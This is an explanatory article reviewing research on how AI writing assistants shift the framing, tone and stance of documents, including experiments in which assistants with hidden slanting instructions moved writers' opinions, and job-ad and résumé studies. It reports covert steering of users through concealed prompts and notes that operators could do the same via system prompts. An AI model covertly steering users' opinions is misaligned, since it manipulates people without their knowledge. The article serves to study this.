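# How AI writing assistants change the values in the documents people delegate to them

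## How writing assistants work and where values enter a document

A writing assistant is software, built on a large language model (LLM), that completes, edits or drafts text for a person. An LLM is an AI system that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The model computes which word or part of a word is likely to come next, given all the text so far, then adds one and repeats. Developers train it further to follow instructions, so that when a person asks it to "make this sound more professional", it rewrites the paragraph.

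People use writing assistants for job ads, references, policy papers, application essays and a lot of ordinary email. The assistant usually makes the text read more smoothly. It may also change the emphasis, the warmth and how firmly the text takes a side, and the person who signs it may not have asked for any of these changes. The room for such changes depends partly on how much of the text the person wrote.

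### Four modes of help

In inline completion, the assistant suggests the next few words or the next sentence as the person types, and the person accepts, changes or ignores the suggestion. Researchers call this co-writing. The person chooses the topic and writes the opening and usually most of the text, but an accepted suggestion can supply the end of a sentence and sometimes its point.

In polishing, a person pastes in a finished text and asks for a better version. The content is the person's own, but the wording that comes back may not be. These requests vary in scope. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), an experiment in which students wrote essays with ChatGPT, counts a request to "revise, improve, rephrase, or restructure existing text" as editing and classifies proofreading separately. One student's proofreading request read "use appropriate grammer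 and capitalization". In principle, a request like this leaves the argument unchanged, while a request to improve the text allows the assistant to change almost anything.

When someone asks for a draft with a short request, they supply a purpose and a few facts, and the assistant supplies the order, the tone, the examples and often the reasons. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of the request affects the result. In the study, 1,501 UK adults rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a full paragraph. A model received one of these three inputs and wrote its own paragraph, which the participant could edit. Other people then read the paragraphs and judged the writers. Across 20 rating scales of 100 points each,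 ratings for assisted and unassisted text differed by an average of 10.5 points when the model received only the number and 10.2 when it received the bullet points, so the bullet points constrained the model hardly more than the number did. The gap fell to 6.0 when the model was told to "improve" the full paragraph and 4.8 when it was told to "rewrite" it.

Delegating a document means having the assistant draft or edit it and reviewing only the result. People give up the most control over a text they wrote when they delegate a long series of edits to it. Each round starts from the output of the previous one, so less of each later version is the person's own, and a change that slips in early is part of the document by the end.

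People use writing assistants in different ways. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 55 people an LLM to use as they liked while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Some asked it for ideas or a review of their own draft, some wrote an opening paragraph and had it write the rest, and some requested the whole essay. Twelve would not let it generate the essay at all. The researchers classified 28 of the 55 as keeping the generated share below 40%.

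### How common each mode is

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on ChatGPT's own logs and gives the fullest picture of its use. The study used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product, from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Writing was one of three topics that together made up nearly 80% of conversations, and it was the leading use at work. According to an excerpt from the paper in National Review, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and in about two-thirds of all writing messages users asked ChatGPT to modify their text rather than produce something new.

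By that count, polishing is about twice as common as drafting. But "modifying" includes translation and summary, and requests to edit or critique the user's own text made up 10.6% of all messages. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scheme to 37,845 conversations from people who had agreed to share their chats in return for free access. Writing made up 33.2% of the total, but translation (9.1%) and fiction (8.5%) were each slightly more common than editing or critique (8.1%).

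Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Total use multiplied over the same period, so the number of writing requests still rose. In the OpenAI data that Ma and colleagues use for comparison, writing made up 28.1% of all messages and 39.6% of those sent for work. By August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) counted more than a billion users, writing was still among the three leading uses.

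People also use AI in office software more to edit existing text than to generate new text. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. The share was well above average in occupations that produce job ads and official papers. In human resources and administration, 31% of prompts were requests to refine content and 12% to generate it, and in government the figures were 34% and 13%. Between June and September 2025, refinement rose from under 22% to 28.5% of all prompts, while generation stayed level.

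People who ask for edits seldom want only proofreading. In a story-writing experiment reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 100 people with access to an AI tool made 357 requests. Of these, 38% were for editing, 30% for full drafts, 14% for advice on the story, and 3% for spelling or grammar checks.

No comparable figure exists for inline completion, because chat logs contain only what people type into a chat window, and the Microsoft data leave out help that appears directly inside a document or an email. Long delegated editing is also hard to count, because OpenAI's consumer data exclude company accounts and its coding agent, Codex. Delegation may not be growing everywhere. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the OpenAI study, analyzed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan,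 and found that task delegation did not grow over three years.

Prevalence can also be estimated from published text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026. One page in ten showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited it. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release the share was over a third, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew Research Center explains in its account of the method that such pages make up 10% to 15% of a sample and are not a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate. On .gov pages in early 2026 it flagged 0.76%, or about five pages out of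 669, too few to support any conclusion about official writing. This kind of detector also cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI drafted.

### Framing, tone, stance and implicit values

This invented example shows what an assistant can change in a single sentence. A manager writes in a job ad, "You will work most Saturdays, and if you need your hand held, do not apply," and asks an assistant to polish it. The assistant returns: "This role offers a dynamic schedule, including some weekends, and will suit a self-motivated team player who enjoys a challenge."

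One change, from "most Saturdays" to "some weekends", is a factual error. A careful manager might catch it, but the other changes are harder to identify.

Framing is which aspects of a subject a text emphasizes and how it describes them. The new sentence presents Saturday work as something the job offers, whereas the manager presented it as a condition of the job. Tone is the attitude toward the reader that the wording conveys, which here has changed from brusque to welcoming. Stance is the position a text takes for or against something, and how strongly. The manager was firmly against applications from people who need close supervision, but the new sentence expresses only a mild preference for the "self-motivated".

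Implicit values are what a text treats as good, normal or important without saying so. The manager's version implies that self-reliance is good and that a blunt warning is an acceptable way to address a stranger. The polished version implies that being a team player is good, a quality the manager never mentioned, and that the right person will enjoy the challenge of irregular hours.

The request was for polish, but the sentence now describes a somewhat different job and a different employer. These changes don't make the sentence worse, and many managers and some applicants would prefer it.

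### How a model comes to have leanings

Part of the explanation is that a model reproduces patterns in its training text, which contains more of some kinds of writing than others. Bestvater and colleagues give the example of the em dash, which is common in journalism and academic prose and which models use far more than most people do. Models can pick up habits of framing in the same way. If most job ads in the training text are upbeat, a model asked to write a job ad will probably write an upbeat one.

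Training on human preferences also influences what an LLM writes. People compare alternative answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict those picks, then adjust the LLM until its answers score well. What the raters tend to like becomes the default for everyone. The findings of Röttger and colleagues fit this account. The changes writers said they would accept most readily, such as seeming clearer or more informative, also tended to be the largest. The three models they tested, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, never shifted readers' impressions in significantly opposite directions on any measure, which suggests a cause common to the three companies. The experiment does not show whether that cause is the training text or the preference training.

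The company that builds a product on top of a model, called the operator, can add its own leanings through a system prompt. The model receives these instructions before the user's request, and the user normally never sees them. An operator of an email tool might ask for friendly, concise replies, and every customer's email will then lean toward that style. Instructions do not always override training. Röttger and colleagues added 113 words telling the model to preserve the writer's position, but it still made writers seem more extreme than their own paragraphs did, with no significant improvement.

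A bias, whatever its origin, matters more when it consistently favors one direction. It shifts a thousand letters the same way, though each may look normal on its own, whereas random errors would roughly cancel out.

### The text, the writer and the reader

Influence can land in three places, and evidence about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The text is the easiest to study because researchers can compare versions. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and compared the students' own revisions with those that three LLMs made of the same drafts. They found that the LLMs changed the meaning as well as the style. However, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which LLMs made styles more alike but left the overall meaning intact.

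An assistant can change the values in a document and leave the writer's own views as they were. The manager in the example can publish the cheerful sentence without changing their mind about Saturdays and hand-holding. To find out whether an assistant changes writers' opinions, researchers have to survey people after they write and compare their answers with those of people who wrote without one, as the co-writing experiments do.

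Readers usually have only the final text to go on. Röttger and colleagues had 10,017 people judge paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI, and they rated writers as 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the writers had used it. This result concerns readers' impressions rather than the decisions they go on to make. For the job ad, the outcomes that matter are whether someone who cannot work Saturdays applies anyway, or whether someone the blunt version would have put off turns out to be the best candidate.

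People who study or build these tools interpret such effects in three ways. Some think assistants steer writers, without their noticing, toward wording and sometimes opinions they would not have reached alone. Others think assistants mostly help people say what they already mean, and that writers who read and approve the result have made it their own. Still others think no wording is neutral, so some influence is unavoidable and somebody should choose it openly.

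## The view that assistants steer writers without their noticing

Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and their colleagues, a group centered on Cornell University, argue that a writing assistant can persuade the person using it without addressing them. If a model produces one opinion more often than others, people who write with it will express that opinion more often, and some will come to hold it.

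Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, call this steering "latent persuasion". In ordinary persuasion, someone designs a message for an audience. Latent persuasion can be unintended, because a model may lean one way by accident and the company that built it may not know. The researchers compare the effect to that of a default option, which people tend to accept because it is convenient, except that a default is visible and a model's leaning usually isn't.

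People who hold this view also worry about scale. Millions of people may write with the same model, others read what they write, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. Small shifts could then matter in a close vote. Naaman says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

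### The social media experiment

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants replied to a mock Reddit thread with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers wanted a topic on which people had mixed views but were willing to deliberate. A control group of 507 wrote without an assistant, 508 people had an assistant set to favor social media, and 491 had one set against it.

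The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a participant paused, a suggestion began to appear about 1.5 seconds later, letter by letter. The participant could accept it one word at a time with the tab key, ask for another, or keep typing. To create the slant, the researchers inserted a hidden line before the participant's text, asking for an explanation of why social media is good (or bad) for society. The model still tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when it only finished a sentence the participant had begun.

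A separate group of 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad.

Some of the effect came from paid participants pressing tab to finish sooner. On a scale from -1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, and about one in four participants accepted no suggestions.

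The more important result comes from the survey that followed. In it, 45% of those who had written with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favorable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one moved it by 0.19 in the other direction. Researchers usually call effects of this size small. The text itself shifted by 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as far as people's stated opinions.

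Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups valid, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds. To find out, the researchers asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, but the assistant had already slightly influenced those answers.

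### Testing, fracking and the death penalty

The 2023 result did not show whether participants had simply learned something from the suggestions, which often contain arguments that could reasonably change someone's mind. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, Science Advances, March 2026) takes up this question and reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total.

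In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favor testing. The suggestions were phrases of about 24 words, according to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without its help. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones, to make the purpose harder to guess.

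People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than unaided writers did, on a scale where 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes. The list had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working one side's case into their own writing. The comparison is good evidence that information alone doesn't explain the shift, provided both groups took in the arguments equally well. They may not have, because a list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears at the cursor just when the writer is looking for something to say.

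The second experiment supplied the missing baseline by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant began "In my view," the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier position toward the assistant's, while the control group did not move. This answers Jakesch and colleagues' doubt about whether their own result would hold for more than one topic and for issues on which people have firmer views.

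In the first experiment, roughly 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. But in the same article, Williams-Ceci says that attitudes "shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could mean that these participants shifted as a group, or only that the average shift held when they were included.

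The refusers weren't a random subset either. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less from it. If the same was true here, the refusers started further from the assistant's position than the average participant, so comparing them with all unaided writers would understate any shift.

Some independent evidence suggests that seeing suggestions affects people even when they don't use them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,291 writing sessions, found that the odds of a participant writing about a topic in their own words were 1.65 times as high when they had seen a suggestion on it. This is a correlation, and it concerns what people write about rather than what they believe.

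### Noticing the slant, and being warned about it

After the 2023 task, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 10% of those who shared the assistant's view said they were not, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed said the suggestions were balanced and reasonable. About 34% of those who agreed with the assistant, who also accepted more of its help, thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed. In the 2026 experiments, Science News reports, roughly three-quarters of participants with the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

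These questions are a rough measure of noticing. "Balanced" and "reasonable" mean different things, so a participant could see that every suggestion favored testing and still find each one reasonable, especially if the suggestions had just persuaded them. The answers show that few people objected to the slant, but they probably overstate how many failed to notice it.

Warning participants is a better test of this view, because it tells them about the bias. In the second 2026 experiment, some participants learned that the assistant was biased before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. Neither group shifted measurably less than people who had no warning. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, "and nothing helped." Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to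 work, since similar ones have helped against misinformation.

If people shift even when they know about the bias, failing to notice it cannot be the main reason they shift, and telling them about it would not help much. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found that disclaimers did not lead writers to edit AI text more often.

Warning people that an AI is biased sometimes makes it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to talk them out of it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored sources close to the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.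 Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with it. The warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

The warning may explain part of the difference, because it gave people a partisan reason to resist. The setting may also contribute, since people talking to a chatbot can see that it is arguing for a position and can reply, while people using autocomplete are busy writing their own argument.

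The failed warnings may also have reduced the shift by an amount too small for the experiment to detect. A 28% cut in a half-point shift is 0.14 of a point, which would be easy to miss with 1,097 people divided among several conditions. The result does make it unlikely that a warning removes most of the effect. Even DiGiuseppe and Robison's much more pointed message left nearly three-quarters of the persuasion in place.

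Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear during writing, next to the biased suggestion. Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks AI for help, so that he knows the idea started with him.

### Why writing might change the writer's mind

Psychologists knew long before language models that people who write in favor of a position tend to move toward it. Williams-Ceci names three possible explanations and says the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them. But the explanations lead to different predictions, and some existing results are relevant to those predictions.

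According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their behavior conflicts with their attitudes, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude. Someone who opposes standardized testing but has just written a paragraph in its favor may decide they oppose it less than they thought. On this account, the shift should be largest among people who started out opposed and included the assistant's arguments in their essays. People who already agreed, or who wrote nothing they disbelieved, should hardly change their views.

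The theory also predicts that people who choose to write against their own view should feel more dissonance than people who have little choice, and so should change their view more (Sleegers et al., 2024, *When replication fails*). A project involving 39 laboratories and 4,898 participants tested this with student essays in favor of higher tuition fees. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that students who wrote for the increase changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral essay, but that those who had a choice changed no more than those who had none.

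That result supports the Cornell group's general case, because writing for a position seemed to move people toward it in a large study unrelated to AI. But it weakens dissonance as one explanation, because the effect most specific to dissonance did not appear.

Self-perception theory explains the shift in opinion without assuming that people feel discomfort. It holds that people work out what they think partly by observing what they do, much as they would work out what somebody else thinks. OpenTextBC's *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* gives the example of a student who is unsure how he feels about schoolwork and looks to his recent behavior for an answer. A person with no settled view on fracking could reread their essay, see that it is against fracking, and conclude that they are too. The shift should therefore occur mostly among people who were undecided.

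The theory also implies that a warning should help, because an essay is poorer evidence of what a participant believes if they know that a biased tool supplied the arguments. The warnings failed, which counts somewhat against self-perception. This is not decisive, since participants wrote most of the text in the 2023 posts themselves and might well have seen the 2026 essays as their own too.

The third explanation is biased scanning. A person building a case searches memory for points that support it and neglects the rest, so the supporting points come to mind when they answer the survey question. This explanation fits the refusers best, because a suggestion can set off the search even if the writer accepts none of it, and the writer may then supply the arguments unaided. It would also explain why a warning does so little, since knowing that a suggestion is biased doesn't bring the opposing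 arguments to mind.

The older evidence for biased scanning is mixed. According to McGraw Hill's *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, Janis and Gilmore developed the idea in 1965 as a rival to dissonance, and argued that very high pay spoils the effect by making people suspicious. *The Role of Biased Scanning in Counterattitudinal Advocacy* reports two experiments that tested the prediction that people offered more money would attend more to the other side's arguments and change their minds more. Payment made no difference to either. But these experiments tested how money affects scanning, and a suggestion at the cursor might direct a writer's attention in a way that money does not.

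The explanations suggest different remedies. If biased scanning causes the shift, asking writers to list arguments on both sides after they finish should undo much of it, and the shift should fade as the one-sided arguments become harder to recall. If self-perception is the cause, marking which sentences came from the assistant should help. Randomly assigning writers to these two steps would help identify the cause more than another general warning would.

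In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence and by roughly the same amount throughout. This doesn't fit well with a simpler explanation they considered, that the assistant gradually convinces people with good arguments, because the lean would then have grown over the course of a post. They also considered whether people go along with the assistant out of politeness, as they might with a human partner, but found little sign of this in participants' comments.

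### Whether a built-in slant is a fair test

In all three experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. Few people knowingly use an assistant instructed to oppose fracking, so ordinary products could have a much smaller effect.

Jakesch and colleagues accept that most deployed models will be less one-sided. They chose a strong slant to learn what such a tool could do, including if someone meant to misuse it. They add that their design understates the effect in another respect, because participants used the assistant once, while people use real ones repeatedly. Naaman answered more directly in 2026. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, he called deliberately built-in bias "a very plausible scenario".

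He has a point that slanting an assistant takes little effort. The 2023 slant consisted of two short hidden instructions, and any company that builds a product on a model can put something similar in its system prompt. This supports the claim that companies could steer their users, but it is not evidence that they are doing so. Bhat and colleagues, who include Jakesch and Naaman, similarly say that the strongest implications of their work concern systems that offer opinionated suggestions.

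Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) compared slanted and neutral assistants in *Contaminated Collaboration*. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a person described in a short biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote unaided, some used a chatbot with a neutral instruction, and some used one with a hidden instruction to steer men and women toward stereotypical jobs. A classifier then measured the share of sentences that described the person as independent or achieving.

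When students wrote unaided, this share was 0.117 higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 0.242 with the slanted assistant and 0.032 with the neutral one. The slanted model writing alone produced a gap of 0.343, so the gap was about 70% as large when students used that model but wrote the final text themselves. Nearly all of the change came from plans for women.

The neutral assistant produced less stereotyped essays than students wrote by themselves, although with groups of about 40, the difference could be due to chance. An earlier study by Wambsganss and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues discuss, found no gender bias in students' German peer reviews, but the assistant in that study had shown no measurable bias to pass on.

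A writer's existing habits can also outweigh an assistant's slant. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Baumler and Daumé III in which people kept writing stereotyped stories even when the software suggested words that went against the stereotype.

Together, these results suggest that the size of the influence depends heavily on the slant. Editing experiments like that of Abdulhai and colleagues test more directly how far ordinary assistants change a text with no instruction to take sides.

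### Who took part, and what they wrote

The participants in the 2023 study came from Prolific and earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and nobody would hold them to what they wrote. A civil servant who has to defend a policy paper might resist the assistant's influence more than they did, while a busy manager might resist it less.

Paid participants may also try to give researchers the answers they seem to want. Jakesch and colleagues checked for this, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions. Hossain and colleagues found that a slant carried over into the writing of students in a supervised lab, which suggests that the effect on text is not limited to online panels, but they did not measure attitudes.

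It is unknown whether expertise helps writers resist this influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on grant proposals and isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". The failed warnings are a reason to doubt her confidence, but the experiments did not test experts writing about their own subjects.

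The form of help matters too. The attitude experiments used inline completion, whereas many people who ask ChatGPT for writing help paste in their own text. Longer contributions may have a stronger influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes a study by Dhillon and colleagues in which suggestions influenced users' opinions, especially when the suggestions were whole paragraphs. But all three psychological explanations depend on the writer's own activity, and someone who delegates a whole letter does very little writing. Delegation could therefore have less effect on the writer's opinions than inline completion does, even while changing the document more.

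Dhillon and colleagues' result is also useful because it comes from outside the Cornell group. Four of the six people who wrote the 2026 paper also wrote the 2023 one. The two papers' results support each other across different topics, models and designs, but a full replication of the attitude shift by an unconnected team would strengthen the case considerably.

### How long the shift lasts

The Cornell experiments measured opinions in the same session as the writing. The second 2026 experiment compared those opinions with a baseline taken weeks earlier, but didn't measure them again weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues, explaining why the 2023 study did participants little harm, wrote that the shift was "likely transient, inconsequential" and no greater than shifts that ordinary advertising produces. They also sent participants an explanation of the experiment and a link to a nonpartisan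 summary of the arguments.

A brief shift from one session could still have a serious effect on society if people use the assistant every day, because each use could renew the shift before it fades. These experiments did not test repeated use.

In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), some participants wrote from the perspective of people they disagreed with. Immediately afterwards, about 68% had improved on the study's measure of stance, and 46% still had at follow-up. The share who had become less hostile toward opponents fell from about 60% to 38% over the same period. Among participants who debated instead, about half still showed improvement on both measures at follow-up, but the differences between groups were not statistically reliable. If co-writing with an AI assistant has similar effects, a good part of the change will fade and some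 will remain.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found effects still present after 14 to 16 days. But only 47 of its 53 participants returned for the follow-up, and they had talked with a chatbot rather than written with one.

An experiment to settle the question would record people's opinions weeks in advance, as the second 2026 study did. It would then randomly assign them to an assistant that favored one side, one that favored the other, a neutral one, or none. Half of each group would write once, and half would write several times a week for a month on various subjects, with the slant appearing only when the chosen issue came up. The researchers would ask about the issue right after the last session, then two weeks, three months and six months later. The later questions should arrive in what looks like an unrelated survey, so that participants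 don't try to be consistent with their earlier answers. Participants couldn't be debriefed until the end, and an ethics board might accept that delay if the issue were fracking but not if it were an upcoming election.

A study of whether the effect lasts would need to be large, but not impossibly large. In the 2023 experiment, the two groups given slanted assistants ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If half of that gap remained at the final survey, having the usual 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 400 people in each group at that point, and more at the start to allow for dropouts. Comparing a single slanted group with unaided writers would take about 1,600 in each, because the remaining difference would be only 0.1 standard deviations.

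If the gap in opinions disappeared within two weeks among people who wrote with the assistant once but persisted for months among those who wrote with it regularly, the Cornell group's concern about everyday use would be justified. If it disappeared in both groups, the assistant would still have changed what people wrote and published, but its effect on their opinions would be temporary.

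## The view that assistants help writers say what they mean

The opposing view starts from the fact that the writer asked for help. Someone who pastes a letter into ChatGPT has usually read it and decided it isn't good enough, and might once have asked a colleague to look it over. They can also reject the new version, as some people did in the experiments by Jakesch, Abdulhai and their colleagues. On this view, a person who reads the new version and sends it has made its wording their own, as a minister does with a speechwriter's draft.

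People who hold this view can also object to measuring an assistant's effect by how far it moves a text from the writer's own draft, because the draft is often a poor record of what the writer meant. An electrician applying for work in a second language may sound curt because she doesn't know the usual polite phrases, and spelling mistakes can make a careful person look careless. When an assistant fixes these problems, its changes bring the text closer to what the writer meant. The argument is strongest for people who find writing hard, since their drafts are likely to be furthest from what they mean.

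Economists who study hiring have measured whether readers of assisted text draw the right conclusions about its writer. This is close to whether the text says what the writer means, which is hard to measure.

### Half a million résumés

The best evidence for this view comes from a field experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work, reported in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025). The experiment included 480,948 people who registered there in June and July 2021 and whose profiles serve as résumés on the site. A randomly chosen half had a tool that underlined mistakes in their profile, suggested corrections, and gave advice on word choice and tone. The tool could not write a paragraph or respond to a request. Most of the jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language, and the average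 résumé was about 70 words long.

More than half of these people never finished registering. The main analysis covers the 194,700 whose profiles the platform approved and who had written something in them. In these job seekers' first month, employers hired 3.09% of those without the tool and 3.34% of those with it, a relative increase of 8%. The two groups sent similar numbers of applications and asked for similar pay, so the difference came from how employers responded to the résumés.

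The people hired from the group with the tool earned an average of $19.01 an hour, 10% more than the $17.25 earned by those hired from the other group. Workers almost always received the rate they had asked for, so employers were apparently choosing more expensive workers rather than paying the same workers more.

If better writing had tricked employers into these choices, they should have been disappointed afterwards, especially at the higher price. Wiles and colleagues checked the ratings that employers give at the end of a contract, which workers never see. The averages were 8.56 out of 10 with the tool and 8.63 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers also rehired workers from both groups equally often.

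The similar ratings are weaker evidence than they look because only about 7% of the hires in the assisted group were extra ones. The rest would probably have found work anyway, so even poor extra hires would barely lower the average. The reported figures imply an average rating of about 7.6 for the extra hires, a point below everyone else, with a wide margin of error. A simulation by Wiles and colleagues suggests the extra hires were unlikely to be as much as 2.4 points worse, but they could have been somewhat worse. The experiment also couldn't show how many of the extra jobs would otherwise have gone to other applicants. The published paper discloses that Wiles and Horton received funding from the marketplace.

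The tool reduced errors by 5% overall, and by more for people from countries where English is not the native language. But hiring rose by about the same proportion for them (8.4%) as for people from English-speaking countries (7.4%).

The researchers did not ask jobseekers whether the corrected résumé described them better. The results show that the help was useful to jobseekers and did not badly mislead employers, as one would expect if the tool made the jobseekers' meaning clearer. But a résumé can attract an employer and still sound unlike the jobseeker.

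### Clarity and signaling

Wiles and colleagues compare two explanations of why good writing gets people hired. In the "clarity view", a well-written résumé makes it easier to see what the applicant can do. In the "signaling view", which goes back to a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, good writing is itself evidence of ability, because less able people find it harder to produce.

An example with invented numbers makes the difference easier to see. Suppose there are 100 jobseekers, 50 of them skilled and worth $30 an hour to an employer, and 50 unskilled and worth $10. Employers can't observe skill directly, so they pay each person what they expect that person to be worth.

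In the clarity model, a skilled person who makes the effort can write a résumé that shows their skill, but an unskilled person has no skill to show, however well they write. The effort required varies from person to person and is unrelated to skill. If 20 of the 50 skilled people find the effort worthwhile, employers pay them $30. Employers can't tell the other 30 skilled people from the 50 unskilled ones, so they pay all 80 the average, (30 × $30 + 50 × $10) / 80, or $17.50.

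Now a writing tool reduces the effort, and 40 skilled people write clear résumés. Twenty more people earn $30 instead of $17.50. Only 10 skilled people remain among the workers employers can't tell apart, so pay for that group falls to (10 × $30 + 50 × $10) / 60, or $13.33. The unskilled lose $4.17 an hour because fewer skilled people are raising the average. Employers still get what they pay for in every case, which would explain why they were no less satisfied. If some skilled people would turn down $17.50 but accept $30, employers will also make more hires at higher wages.

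In the signaling model, writing well is evidence of skill only because unskilled people can't do it. At first, the 50 skilled people write well and earn $30, and the other 50 earn $10. Then a writing assistant lets everyone write well. Employers who haven't realized this pay $30 for workers worth $20 on average. Once they realize it, they pay everyone $20, because they can't tell from a résumé who is skilled.

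Wiles and colleagues favor the clarity view because they found no such disappointment. They say writing jobs may be an exception, but their sample of those jobs was too small to tell.

The clarity model assumes that an unskilled person can't produce a convincing résumé. This is reasonable for a tool that corrects text. Fixing the spelling in "three years of Pyhton" helps someone who has programmed for three years. But a tool that can generate a plausible account of those three years can do it for anyone. The 2023 version of the paper predicted that writing assistance would probably "ruin" writing as a signal of ability, and the published version recommends only "nongenerative" help to platforms.

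### When AI writes the first draft

Two of the same researchers, Wiles and Horton, later tested a tool that did generate text, this time for employers. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025) reports their experiment from the summer of 2023 with people about to post their first job on an online marketplace. A randomly chosen group was offered a full draft written by GPT-3.5 Turbo from a sentence or two describing the job, and about 75% accepted. Most left the draft unedited, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, although the page asked them to review it and make it their own.

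Employers who had the offer were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. But each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, so the total number of hires hardly changed (1.19 × 0.85 = 1.01).

The posts also became more generic. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an employer who needed "someone" to build an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business publications. The draft raised the standard to "an expert" and asked for research skills, attention to detail and time management skills, none of which the employer had mentioned. It added no details about the task, such as which publications to search or for what period.

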